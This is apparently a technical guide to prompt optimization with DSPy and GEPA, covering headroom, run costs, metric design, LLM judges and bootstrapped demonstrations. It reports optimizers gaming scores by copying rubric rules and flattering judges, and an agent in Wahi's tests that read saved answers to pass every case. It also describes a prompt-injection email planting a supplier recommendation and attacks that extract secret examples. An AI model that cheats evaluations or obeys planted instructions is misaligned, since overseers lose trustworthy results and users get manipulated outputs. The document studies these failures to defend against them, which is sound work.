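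One optimizer's failure does not prove that a task has no headroom. On the financial task with gpt-6, ESPO adopted no new prompt, but GEPA raised the held-out score from 0.70 to 0.84. Part of that gain came from rules GEPA had inferred from the scoring. Yang and Li have no verified scores for the component search on this task and model, so nobody knows whether it would have missed the gain too.

### Why varied tasks are harder to optimize

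An optimizer also needs to be able to tell a better prompt from a worse one. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, worked out when the scores allow this. Suppose that N prompts each answer K questions M times, and every answer is right or wrong. The variance in the prompts' measured scores is then, on average,

(N − 1)/N² · Σ vₙ/(KM) + (1/N) · Σ (pₙ − p̄)².

The first term is noise from the model's varying answers. Here vₙ is the average of q(1 − q) over the questions, where q is the chance that prompt n gets a given question right. The second term is the real difference between prompts. Here pₙ is the true success rate of prompt n over all K questions, and p̄ is the average of those rates. An optimizer makes progress when the second term is large compared with the first.

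Averaging over more questions reduces the noise, but it can also shrink the real difference between two prompts' scores. For example, if prompt A gets one question right 80% of the time and another 40%, and prompt B does the reverse, they differ by 40 points on each question but both average 60%. If A were better on both questions, averaging would preserve its lead.

Gao and colleagues measured the real differences between prompts and the noise, using 16 prompts and 128 answers per question from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On AIME, where each math problem may call for a different approach, the real differences shrank faster than the noise as they added problems. On IFBench, the ratio of real differences to noise held steady, because a prompt that helps a model follow one precise instruction tends to help with others.

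They then trained a model to write better prompts, using accuracy as the reward. Training on all 30 problems from AIME 2024 did not improve accuracy. Training on only the two problems where results differed most between prompts raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 47% to 54%. This was the best result from several subsets. Another pair reached 50%, and a single problem lowered accuracy to 45%. On IFBench, the full set of 64 training examples worked better than any smaller subset they tried.

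GEPA did not improve AIME scores in these tests, though Agrawal and colleagues had reported a ten-point gain with GPT-4.1 Mini. Gao and colleagues tested only two small Qwen3 models with pass-or-fail scoring, so the pattern may differ for larger models. Still, their analysis gives a team with mixed traffic a reason to compare prompts separately on each type of request, because an average over billing questions and technical faults might hide that a prompt is much better for one of them.

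A program's structure can make the outcome of optimization harder to predict. In *MAS-PromptBench*, a benchmark for systems of several cooperating agents, GEPA improved single agents on all five tasks, but its effects on multi-agent systems ranged from large gains to severe drops. The kind of edit may also matter. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) found that edits that made prompts more complex were associated with worse results on math and multi-step questions, while step-by-step instructions were associated with better results on logic tasks. The study was observational, so it can't show that the edits caused these differences.

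### What a run costs

Most of the calls in an optimization run go to testing candidates. A rough estimate is

model calls ≈ candidates × validation examples × repeats × calls per example + reflection calls.

For a program with two modules and an LLM judge, each validation example needs three calls, so scoring 12 candidates on 100 examples takes 3,600 calls. Scoring each candidate three times to reduce noise raises that to 10,800. For GEPA, the count should include only the candidates that reach full validation, plus a few calls for each rewrite that fails the first test.

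DSPy's *GEPA in depth* estimates that, with 100 examples and two modules, the three preset budgets of 6, 12 and 18 candidates require about 1,330, 1,740 and 2,045 scored runs. At one call per module, the middle budget would need about 3,500 calls to the program's model, not counting any calls to a judge. GEPA can slightly exceed a set budget because it checks the limit only between rounds. Giummarra and colleagues set limits of 1,200 and 400 scored runs and used 1,220 and 445.

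An optimization run usually costs a modest amount of money. According to DSPy, a typical simple run costs about $2 and takes about ten minutes, though costs range from a few cents to tens of dollars. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) measured an average cost of $11.34 per task for GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini, including the final test.

Victor Dibia of Microsoft Research writes that most of the cost of a run comes from evaluation, not the optimizer. The claim appears in the abstract for *Agents That Improve Over Time* (2026), a QCon AI talk scheduled for 15 to 16 December 2026. DSPy includes a warning that reflection often costs more than evaluation if a strong model does the reflecting and a cheap one runs the program. Its middle budget involves 12 to 36 reflection calls and 3,500 evaluation calls. Even with 36 reflection calls, each would have to cost nearly 100 times as much as an evaluation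 call for the totals to match. That can happen when an expensive model reads long traces, but evaluation will usually cost more, especially with an LLM judge.

A simpler search can be cheaper. Chen tested an APE-style search without reflection on six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini. On average, it matched GEPA's accuracy with 55% fewer runs, at $7.70 per task. But Chen compared the two only once per task, and their accuracy differed widely on some tasks. GEPA was six points ahead on HotpotQA and five behind on HoVer. The simple search did poorly on HoVer until Chen gave it about as many runs as GEPA.

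The price of the run leaves out two larger costs. The first is the staff time needed to collect examples and write a metric. According to Dibia's abstract, the experience of creating evaluations is one of the two things that decide whether teams adopt optimization. The second is that a longer prompt costs more on every request. In one of Giummarra and colleagues' MATH-500 tests, GEPA's prompt increased the combined input and output tokens per request by 63%, even though the answers became shorter. At a million requests a month, those extra tokens would cost far more than an $11 run.

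### Cheap tests to run first

A few checks can rule out a pointless run before anyone sets up an optimizer:

1. Read 30 to 50 failures and note the step where each began and its likely cause: missing knowledge, cut-off output, or a misread instruction or format. If few belong to the last group, work on retrieval, the model or the pipeline instead.
2. Raise the output limit and run the failures again.
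3. Paste the missing facts into some of the failed requests. If the answers become correct, the program needs better retrieval or a few added facts.
4. Write the obvious rule by hand, such as the exact form of the answer, and score it. If it fixes most of the failures, an optimizer may have little left to find.
5. Score the current prompt several times, then score about ten very different prompts on the same examples. If the prompts differ no more than the repeats do, an optimizer will struggle to choose between them. Zhang and colleagues offer a headroom test that takes about ten minutes. Small samples reveal only large effects, since each answer is worth five points in a set of 20.
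6. Estimate the cost of the run and of a longer prompt in production, and compare both with the value of the few points it might gain.

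## Setting the metric and the limits before the run

An optimizer selects for whatever its metric rewards, including things the developers didn't mean to reward. DSPy's *Building metrics for evaluation and optimization* describes a program that writes haiku about a given place and season. Its metric gives a poem 0 if it names the season and 1 if it doesn't. GPT-5.4-nano scored only 30% because the prompt didn't mention this rule. But the metric checks nothing else, so a blank page would also score 1, as would a shopping list in most cases.

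Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes the problem with two averages. Let J(p) be the true quality of the outputs that prompt p produces, and Ĵ(p) the score that the metric gives them. The optimizer has access only to Ĵ. The metric's error is

g(p) = Ĵ(p) − J(p).

If a judge scores every answer one point too high, g is the same for every prompt and the best prompt still ranks first. Errors that differ between prompts are harmful because the optimizer can raise Ĵ by finding prompts for which g is large.

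### The Dropbox relevance judge

Dash, Dropbox's search tool, relies on an LLM judge that rates how relevant a document is to a query, from 1 (no meaningful connection) to 5 (a perfect match). Dropbox uses the ratings to rank results, produce training data and test changes offline. The best version of the judge ran on OpenAI's o3, which cost too much for the number of ratings Dropbox needed. That version's prompt worked less well on gpt-oss-120b, a cheaper open model, so Wang and Meyerzon used GEPA to rewrite it.

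Their metric compared the judge's ratings with those of human annotators, who had also written a short explanation for each. It was a normalized mean squared error (NMSE), the average squared gap between the two ratings on a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 100. Wang and Meyerzon don't print the formula, but if the scaling divides by the largest possible gap, it is

NMSE = 100 × average of (judge's rating − human's rating)² / 4².

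Under this formula, a miss of one point gives an NMSE of 6.25, and a miss of four points gives 100. GEPA cut the NMSE by 45%, from 8.83 to 4.86, which means the typical miss fell from about 1.2 points to 0.9. Moving the judge to a new model took one or two days instead of one or two weeks, and the cheaper model let Dropbox label 10 to 100 times more data for the same money. The comparison somewhat overstates GEPA's improvement, because Dropbox had tuned the original prompt for o3. Wang and Meyerzon don't report whether the examples behind these figures were held out.

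One of the two problems in Dropbox's early runs was that some candidates copied keywords, usernames and whole phrases from the training documents into the prompt, which raised the training score but didn't help with new documents. GEPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes such copying as normal in early rounds and says that later rounds turn the details into general rules, but Dropbox did not wait for that to happen.

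Other candidates changed the rating scale from 1–5 to 1–3 or 1–4. Wang and Meyerzon don't explain why, but the metric may have contributed. Squared error weights large misses heavily, so an uncertain judge can lower its average error by avoiding extreme ratings. Any system built to treat 5 as the top rating would misread the new ratings.

Wang and Meyerzon's first remedy was to add a reminder to GEPA's feedback on each miss. The feedback already gave the size and direction of the gap, the human's explanation and the judge's reasoning. In the reminder, they forbade exact examples, keywords and changes to basic parameters such as the rating range, and asked for a general rule instead. DSPy passes feedback word for word to the reflecting model, so the model received the reminder each time it wrote a revision. Wang and Meyerzon report that further constraints kept the task definition stable.

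A reminder doesn't enforce its rules, so a candidate prompt that breaks them can still be selected if it scores well. A few lines of code could enforce them by rejecting any prompt that contains a username from the training set or lacks the correct scale.

Dropbox was stricter with the o3 judge, which several of its systems depended on. People wrote short explanations of cases where the judge and the annotators disagreed widely, and the team condensed these into one-line rules. One rule was to rate documents older than a year at least one point lower unless they were clearly evergreen. The optimizer could only choose which of these lines to add to the prompt and how to combine them. Each added line therefore has a known origin and reason, which lines in a free rewrite lack. However, the optimizer can't discover new rules, and testing is still necessary because two sensible rules can interact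 badly.

Dropbox also used MIPROv2 to optimize the prompt for a much smaller model, gemma-3-12b. With the original prompt, 358 of the model's 856 answers were malformed, meaning that other software couldn't parse them. After optimization, nine were. The NMSE fell from 46.88 to 17.26, but it reflects both formatting and agreement with humans, because Dropbox counted each malformed answer as completely wrong. If that means an error of 100, the average error on readable answers rose from about 8.7 to 16.4. The entire gain would then come from formatting, and agreement with humans on readable answers would have worsened, perhaps because the newly readable answers concerned harder documents. Reporting the malformed answers separately from the error on readable ones would settle the question. Dropbox decided that the model was too weak for its highest-quality uses.

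### What the feedback gives away

Detailed feedback can teach an optimizer how the scoring works as well as how to do the task. In Yang and Li's financial analysis test with gpt-6, GEPA raised the score from 0.7039 to 0.8441, partly by picking up how answers were scored. (One passage of their paper prints 0.8914, but the appendix and the follow-up test support 0.8441.) The winning prompt included style rules that fixed the summary's format, required certain names for the financial metrics and warned that violations would fail. Yang and Li scored several aspects of each answer, and GEPA's feedback gave the result for each aspect. The reflecting model reconstructed part of the scoring rubric from these results.

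When Yang and Li deleted the block and ran the prompt again, the score fell to 0.8092, so the block accounted for 0.035 of the 0.140 gain, or about a quarter. They call this part gaming and the rest genuine improvement. Whether the block is gaming depends on what the users need. It supplies a requirement missing from the starting prompt if they want summaries in that format, but it is worthless to them if the format only makes scoring easier. The scores can't be used to decide between these cases because the same scorer produced them all.

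Testing a prompt on a held-out set won't reveal whether it gained points from a rule copied from the rubric, because the rule also raises the score on new examples marked with the same rubric. Detecting this requires a different measure, such as a review by people who don't use the rubric.

GEPA is designed to show the rubric to the reflecting model. Agrawal and colleagues say feedback should include failed rubric items, and GEPA's developers recommend adding reference solutions, advising users "Don't hold anything back". This detail is useful because a metric that returns a bare number gives the reflecting model only the score and a generic caption, which don't show what went wrong. A sensible compromise is to include only information that could safely appear in the production prompt. That usually allows an expert's explanation of a mistake, but it rules out the answer to a particular question.

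In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026), one model writes a prompt for each question by following general guidelines, and an optimizer improves the guidelines. Without limits, the optimizer drifted toward guidelines that led the writing model to put the reference answer into the prompt. No guideline told the model to copy the answer, but it sometimes leaked the answer by accident, and the optimizer favored the guidelines under which this happened. The researchers capped the overlap between prompt and answer. The cap missed prompts that gave away only the conclusion, so they also rejected any prompt containing phrases that typically introduce an answer.

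*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that detect fabricated citations, warns that prompt optimizers leak by default. Both answers and facts about the sample can leak into the prompt. For example, a prompt that mentioned the share of fabricated citations in the sample could score well on that sample but mislead the model on other data.

In a multi-step program, feedback also has to reach the right module. *TextResNet* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when it doesn't. Suppose a search module returns the wrong document and the next module answers faithfully from it. A complaint that the answer is incomplete may lead the optimizer to rewrite the second module's prompt, which then pushes the model to invent the missing facts. DSPy lets a metric score each module's step separately, though most users return the same score for the step and the whole program. Anyone who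 can tamper with the feedback can also steer the prompt, as *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) demonstrates.

### Language models as judges

Some qualities, such as whether an explanation makes sense, are hard to score in code, so developers use an LLM judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running prompt optimizers in production for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. In one run, a judge compared an agent's explanations of contract defects with those of human reviewers. The judge gave higher scores to explanations that used certain standard terms, and the optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects. Most of Wahi's test suites had fewer than 20 cases and he ran each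 test once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Optimizers also exploit requirements that code can check. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) separately optimized 148 prompts that contained instructions such as a minimum length. They then used a language model to look for prompt hacking, their term for changes that make the criteria easier to pass at the user's expense. In one case, a request for at least 50 sentences became one for exactly 65. Other new prompts cut a 300-word limit to 200 or banned words that the original had allowed.

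The model flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of those from PrefPO, the researchers' own optimizer. These rates are rough, because the model also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts and nobody checked its verdicts by hand, but the gap between the two optimizers is large enough to take seriously. When Singhal and colleagues told PrefPO to make minimal changes, the hacking rate fell from 37% to 31%, and the share of prompts that passed in all 20 repeated runs fell from 82.4% to 75.7%. With 148 prompts, either change could be due to chance.

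Before using a judge as a metric, a team should compare its verdicts with people's. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) reports a small check of this kind, using 20 examples on which a judge had given different scores to the outputs of two optimized prompts. Ten volunteers chose the output they preferred, without knowing which prompt had produced it. On average, 87% of them agreed with the judge. Examples with different scores are a good choice because they decide which prompt wins. The check is worth repeating on the winning prompt's outputs, because the search may have found a kind of answer that the judge overrates.

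Developers can also try to improve the judge. *SPLICE* (2026) treats the judge's rubric as a prompt and optimizes it until the judge's rankings of answers are closer to human rankings. The optimized rubric includes an instruction, missing from the original, that low scores on two of the criteria must not lower the overall score.

Wahi had less success with rubrics. His judge rated the code in 54 software directories, and four rounds of rewriting its rubric brought no gain. He then had the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after, and exact agreement with the reference scores rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. That is a gain of five directories over the previous round but only three over the first, and a model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores. Still, the change takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying.

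Human labels can be wrong too. Melcer and colleagues found that wrong training answers did little harm in their tests, but they did serious damage in one of Wahi's runs. A data-loading error had labeled some contracts as compliant even though they lacked tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged them, but the judge counted this as a mistake, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

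### Weighted scores and hard limits

Most tasks have several requirements, and the simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum such as

score = 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × privacy.

With these weights, a prompt that gains five points on accuracy can lose up to 20 points on privacy without lowering its total score. A weighted total works for requirements that people would willingly trade against each other, such as accuracy and brevity, but not for a legal duty.

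Giving two kinds of error equal weight in a metric is still a choice about how much each one matters. The GEPA run in *HALLMARK* used balanced accuracy, which gives the same weight to catching fabricated citations and to accepting real ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 70% to 76%. Its false alarm rate fell from 47% to 22%, but the share of fabricated citations it caught also fell, from 87% to 75%. An editor who mainly wants to catch fabrications might prefer the old prompt. Susnjak (2026), in *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows*, recommends setting the weights by how serious each error is in the particular task. When a model screens papers for a research review, for example, a wrongly rejected study may never be seen again, while a wrongly accepted one adds a few minutes of reading.

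A hard limit rules out such trades, and a team can apply it at three points:

- **When scoring an output.** An output that breaks the rule gets zero, however good it is otherwise. The optimizer still averages over examples, so a prompt that breaks the rule occasionally can win.
- **When choosing a candidate.** The optimizer discards any prompt that broke the rule on any example. This is stricter, but it covers only the examples tested.
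- **In production.** Ordinary code checks each output and blocks it or tries again. This is the only one of the three that can stop a bad output from reaching a user.

Dropbox scored malformed answers as completely wrong, but nine of 856 were still malformed. A system that can't tolerate any malformed answers would also need to check for them in production.

The metric also needs a rule for outputs it cannot score. One of Wahi's early optimizers replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the test software filled in each missing rating as 3 out of 5. The human scores were closer to 3 than to the 4s and 5s the judge had been giving, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The broken prompt won, and only a human audit caught the problem.

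A missing result should therefore get the worst possible score. According to DSPy's *Metrics and evaluation*, the framework's evaluation tool gives a 0 by default when the metric crashes. That is safe if scores run from 0 to 1. But if a team uses negative error as its score, so that higher is better, 0 is a perfect result and the team needs to change the default.

### Limiting what the optimizer may change

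Susnjak divides a program into three layers. The first is the rules of the task, such as the criteria for including a study. The second is the interface, which covers the input and output fields, the permitted labels and the code that reads them. Both stay fixed, and the optimizer may change only the third layer, the instructions on how to apply the rules. To enforce this, Susnjak passes the criteria to the model as an input with each request, outside the text that GEPA edits. Dropbox's rating scale would also belong outside that text.

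This protection is incomplete because Susnjak's starting prompt repeats several of the exclusion rules in its editable part, where GEPA could change them until they conflict with the official criteria. More generally, Wahi distinguishes limits on a prompt's text from limits on the model's behavior. A cap on edits limits the text, but a single permitted line can still change the outputs a great deal.

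Some limits are given to the model as instructions but not enforced. DSPy lets developers replace the component that writes new instructions, and its documentation includes an example with a word limit. The example code gives the limit to the writing model but doesn't count the words in the result, which would take one more line of code.

Wahi now runs checks in code before a language model reviews each proposed change. A change may edit at most two instructions and add one example. It must not tell the agent to read files or run commands, and the prompt must still load and declare the same output format. If a change fails any check, the reviewing model cannot approve it. The optimizer's instructions had allowed four edits and three examples, so the code could reject changes that followed them. Keeping the limits in one shared file would avoid this.

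In about 50 rounds, Wahi's safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes. Checking the prompt's text without running it would have missed six of them, which passed both the code checks and the model's review but lowered the pass rate when tested, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

The limits should also cover what the program can access during a run. In early tests, Wahi's contract agent could read files that included saved answers from previous evaluations. It used them to pass all 47 cases; without file access, it passed 68.1%. One case exposed the cheating because its expected answer was a mistake by the test's author, which the agent would not have reached by analyzing the contract. Wahi now includes an impossible case in each test suite and treats a perfect score as a sign of possible cheating.

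A ban on copying specific details can exclude correct rules, since some of them contain specific numbers. Wahi's test is whether a rule would still be right if someone replaced every case in the evaluation set. A maximum contract length from a published standard passes, but the same number fails if the optimizer inferred it from three contracts that happened to exceed it. The two rules may have identical wording, so a code check can't distinguish them. Wahi leaves the decision to the reviewing model, but a person who knows the standard is better placed to make it.

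## Examples taken from the model's own runs

Besides rewriting instructions, an optimizer can add demonstrations, or worked examples, to a prompt. People can write these by hand, but a program with several modules needs examples of every intermediate step, and few teams have any. DSPy gets them by running the program on training inputs and saving the runs that pass the metric. These bootstrapped demonstrations are easy to make, but each one copies real text into the prompt, including any mistake or private detail that the metric doesn't check for.

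### How DSPy collects demonstrations

The basic optimizer of this kind is BootstrapFewShot. DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family* describes the procedure:

1. DSPy prepares a teacher, the program that will produce the examples. By default this is a copy of the program being optimized, with up to 16 labeled training examples in its prompts. A developer can supply a stronger model instead.
2. The teacher runs on one training input. DSPy first removes that example from the teacher's prompts so that the teacher can't copy the answer.
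3. The metric scores the final output. If the output fails, DSPy moves on, or tries again if the developer has allowed more than one round.
4. If the output passes, DSPy splits the trace into one demonstration per model call, containing that call's inputs and outputs.
5. Each module receives up to four bootstrapped demonstrations. Labeled training examples fill the remaining places, up to 16 in all.

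These limits, and a single round, are the current defaults in DSPy's reference documentation.

Step 4 supplies labels for intermediate steps that the training set doesn't cover. Suppose that one module of a HotpotQA program writes search queries and another answers the question from the documents found. The training set has questions and answers but no queries. When the final answer is right, DSPy saves the queries from that run as examples. Khattab and colleagues found that such examples could replace human-written ones. On the GSM8K math problems, GPT-3.5 solved 72.9% of test problems with bootstrapped demonstrations and 72.4% with demonstrations whose reasoning people had written.

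When a metric returns a number and the developer has not set a threshold, DSPy converts the score to true or false. Python counts every number except zero as true, so an output that scores 0.1 out of 1 passes. According to DSPy, a noisy metric, such as an LLM judge, also makes the choice of demonstrations depend partly on which traces happened to pass.

### Random search over sets of demonstrations

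Some sets of demonstrations work much better than others, so a second optimizer, BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch, builds many sets and compares them. For each set, it shuffles the training set, randomly chooses to use one to four bootstrapped demonstrations, and repeats the procedure above. It then scores each resulting version of the program on the validation set and returns the one with the highest average. MIPROv2 prepares its sets of demonstrations in a similar way before combining them with instructions.

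The search also scores three baselines: no demonstrations, labeled examples only, and a set bootstrapped from the unshuffled data. By default, DSPy's code tries 16 random sets plus these three, for 19 candidates in all, although its guide includes the baselines in the 16.

If the developer supplies no validation set, the code defaults to scoring candidates on the training set. This is risky because some of the questions then appear in the prompt with their answers. With 50 training examples and 16 of them in the prompt, the model could copy the answers to almost a third of the questions. Comments in the code mark this default "FIXME". Supplying a separate validation set avoids the problem.

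Another variant, KNNFewShot, finds the training examples most similar to each new request and bootstraps demonstrations from them. This can help with varied requests, but it makes every request more expensive. It also leaves no fixed prompt to review before release, so a team can check only the pool of training examples.

### Lucky guesses that pass

A metric that checks only the answer can't separate knowledge from luck. Suppose a model faces four-option questions, knows the answer to 60% of them and guesses the rest at random. Out of 100 questions, it gets 60 right from knowledge and about 10 of the other 40 by luck. So 10 of the 70 passing traces, or 14%, are guesses. More generally, if the model knows a share k of the answers and a guessed question passes with probability q, then

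share of guesses = (1 − k)q / [k + (1 − k)q].

A prompt with eight demonstrations drawn at random from a large pool of such traces contains at least one guess with probability 1 − (6/7)⁸, or 71%. The number of attempts changes this a great deal:

| Rule for keeping an example | Share of guesses | At least one guess in 4 | At least one guess in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt | 14% | 46% | 71% |
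| Right on any of three attempts | 28% | 73% | 93% |
| Right on all three attempts | 1% | 4% | 8% |

When DSPy is set to run extra rounds, it accepts an example as soon as one attempt passes. This finds more demonstrations on hard questions but also admits more lucky guesses. Requiring several correct attempts admits fewer guesses, but it finds fewer demonstrations on hard questions and takes more model calls. It also filters out guesses less well if they are not independent, for example because the model tends to choose option B.

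Luck matters less when answers are free text, since a random guess is rarely right. If the module outputs only a letter, a lucky guess may do no harm, because it produces a question with its correct answer, the same as a labeled example. Lucky guesses are a problem when the demonstration includes reasoning, because the prompt then contains an argument that doesn't support its conclusion.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

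A trace can also pass when an intermediate step has failed. If the query module writes a useless query but the answer module produces the right answer from its training, DSPy saves the useless query as an example of how to search. Khattab and colleagues' results suggest that this could happen. One of their simpler HotpotQA programs, running on GPT-3.5, answered 42.3% of development questions correctly but retrieved both relevant passages for only 36.0%. At least one in seven of its correct answers therefore came without both passages, although one may sometimes have been enough.

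Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted faulty solutions with correct answers into six types. In one type, the numbers work out by coincidence, as when a model reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. They then tested leading models of 2025 on 32 problems that a small model had solved only by faulty reasoning. The reasoning was unsound for 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. They chose these problems to provoke such errors, so the rates on ordinary problems should be lower.

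Harder problems seem to make this worse. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on artificial math problems for which a program can check every step. Correct answers nearly always had valid reasoning on problems like those in training, but 31.6% of correct answers to the hardest problems did not. More than half of those faulty traces had no errors in arithmetic or form, but used quantities in a step that didn't depend on them, which a quick reading could easily miss.

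It is less clear that faulty demonstrations lower accuracy. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, built demonstrations from three models' own correct answers to GSM8K problems. Some of these demonstrations gave the right number without justifying it. Pushkin and colleagues automatically filtered out suspect demonstrations and trimmed stray text after the solutions. When Llama-3.1-8B was not asked to think step by step, its accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.2 points. In every other condition, accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points in either direction. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, also cite an older study in which random labels in the demonstrations did little harm on several classification tasks.

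These results concern final answers on fairly easy tasks. Faulty reasoning matters more if users read it, or if an intermediate output triggers a search, a payment or some other action. In those cases, the metric should also check the intermediate steps, which DSPy allows. Khattab and colleagues used a similar check when they had questions without answers, keeping only the traces in which the program's answer matched a retrieved passage.

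People should also read the demonstrations. With the default settings, there are at most four bootstrapped ones per module, so this takes minutes. They can use the checklist in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), although it was written for an LLM judge. The reader looks for guesses, skipped steps, errors of logic or arithmetic, and misused formulas, and marks the earliest step that fails. An LLM judge could screen a larger pool, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found that GPT-4o and two open models were poor at finding such flaws. Newer judges may do better, and a team can test one on a few traces that people have checked. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) compares many traces for the same question and drops the steps that few of them share, though this would not remove an error that the model makes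 consistently.

Keeping only correct traces tends to fill the prompt with easy inputs, because they pass more often. *Hint Tuning* (2026) found a related problem in fine-tuning, where the filter removed mainly long traces from hard problems. A model trained on all 1,000 traces scored 50.0% on a math competition, compared with 43.3% for one trained on only the 421 correct traces. The larger training set may explain part of that gap, and wrong answers are still a poor choice for a prompt. A better remedy is to reserve some places in the prompt for hard inputs and have a person correct their traces if necessary.

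### What production traces bring with them

Real users' requests are attractive training inputs because they match the traffic that the program will receive, but they contain text that nobody wrote for publication. DSPy saves demonstrations in the same file as the program, so a customer's support ticket could end up in a code repository and in the prompt used for every other customer's request. GEPA accidentally copied usernames into instructions at Dropbox, but bootstrapping is designed to copy whole records.

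Telling the model to keep its examples secret is weak protection. *ContextLeak* (2025) tests such defenses by hiding canaries, which are unique made-up strings, in the examples and then sending queries designed to extract them. Its attacks worked against instructions never to disclose the examples and against methods based on differential privacy, which use random noise to limit how much any single example can influence the output. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) studies how a secret in the prompt can affect a model's outputs even after the model has declined to state it.

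It is safest to keep personal and confidential data out of demonstrations altogether. A team can invent cases that resemble the real ones, or replace the identifying details and score the edited prompt again. Removing names may not be enough if the remaining facts still identify one person. A canary test is worth running before release because it can reveal a leak, but it can't prove that there is none.

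Outsiders can also plant instructions in these examples through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email. Suppose an email contains an instruction to recommend a certain supplier, and the program correctly files the email under sales. The trace passes the metric, and the email becomes a demonstration. The planted instruction could then affect every request instead of one. Teams should therefore avoid using unreviewed text from outsiders in demonstrations. When they need such text, a reviewer should check it for anything addressed to the model, even in traces with perfect scores.

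Some demonstrations are correct when collected but become wrong later. Khattab and colleagues' HotpotQA programs searched a 2017 copy of Wikipedia, so a demonstration for the answer module would include passages with facts from that year. In a company's prompt, the outdated fact might be a refund period, which the model could repeat even after the program retrieves the new policy. Teams can reduce this risk by choosing examples whose answers don't change and giving the others an expiry date.

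Licensing becomes an issue when the teacher is a different company's model. DSPy recommends a stronger teacher when a program can't produce good enough examples itself. Some providers restrict what customers may do with outputs, especially using them to train competing models. Putting an output in a prompt is not training, but saved traces can easily become training data later. For example, Khattab and colleagues used the outputs of Llama 2 programs to fine-tune a much smaller model. A lawyer should check the terms for both uses before a team collects the traces. The default teacher runs on the same model as the program, so one provider's outputs don't go into another's model.

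### Errors that pass from one run to the next

A compiled program can serve as the teacher for the next compile. Khattab and colleagues tried this on GSM8K with a GPT-3.5 program that had no separate field for reasoning. Its score on the development set rose from 44.0% after one compile to 64.7% after two. They read the prompts and found that the model was now writing its reasoning in the answer field. The metric scored only the final number, so this counted as a success. In production, it could break software that expects only a number in that field.

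Wang and colleagues argue that flawed solutions will spread in the same way when models train on their own correct answers, though they did not test this. Experiments by Puduppully and colleagues make it plausible. Models they trained on traces with 10% of the text shuffled were as accurate as models trained on clean traces, even on harder problems, but produced no valid traces. If prompts behave similarly, the reasoning could get worse with each compile while the score stays the same.

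Production traces carry this risk even if the developer never chooses an earlier program as the teacher. If the live prompt already contains bootstrapped demonstrations, its outputs imitate them, and demonstrations collected from those outputs are a second generation of bootstrapped examples. Starting each compile from human-labeled examples avoids this. Where that isn't practical, a person should check the new demonstrations against the original sources.

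### The record for each demonstration

DSPy marks a bootstrapped demonstration with a flag, "augmented", that separates it from labeled data. Dsxir, a library with the same algorithm for the Elixir programming language, also stores the round and the position of the source example in the training set. That is enough to trace an example to its origin, but not to decide whether it may stay in the prompt. A fuller record would have five fields:

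| Field | What to record | When it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The original example or request, its date, and any edits | A customer asks for deletion, or a fact changes |
| Consent basis | Why the team may use the text, and the license terms for the data and the teacher's outputs | The terms change, or the team wants to use the example for training |
| Model version | The exact teacher model and prompt, and how many generations of bootstrapping came before | A teacher turns out to have been faulty |
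| Metric result | The score, the pass mark, the metric's version, and how many attempts passed | The metric changes, or someone suspects a lucky guess |
| Reviewer | Who read the demonstration, what they checked, and when it expires | A demonstration is due for another check |

The model doesn't need this information, so each demonstration's record can be kept outside the prompt under its own identifier, next to the record for the whole prompt. If nobody can fill in the source or the consent basis, the demonstration should not ship.

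### When demonstrations are worth including

All this work is worthwhile only if demonstrations add something that instructions can't. They brought many of MIPRO's gains in 2024, but GEPA later did better with instructions alone than MIPROv2 did with instructions and demonstrations. Pushkin and colleagues' results on GSM8K also favor short prompts. Mathstral, a small math model, scored 83.8% with only the question, at most 74.2% with demonstrations from the dataset, and at most 83.6% with demonstrations it generated itself. Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, benefited from its own examples, rising from 67.3% to as much as 77.7%. But it reached 81.4% with just the instruction "Let's think step by step", and 84.4% when 16 of its own examples were added to that instruction.

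*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) concludes that worked examples mainly teach strong models the expected answer format. A sentence stating that format might therefore have the same effect without including anyone's data.

More examples are not always better. Dwivedi and Soni gave five models between zero and eight labeled examples of how to classify news articles. Two models did best with no examples, two with two examples, and one with eight. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 0.91 with no examples to 0.64 with two, where 1 is perfect. The study covered one task and 200 articles, but drops of this size are hard to attribute to chance. On judging tasks, *AltRA-Test* (2026) found that results usually changed little beyond three to five examples. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026), where models ranked texts by difficulty, the first example for each level helped most. It added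 0.080 to the correlation with the correct ranking when the model scored directly, but only 0.016 when the model reasoned by default.

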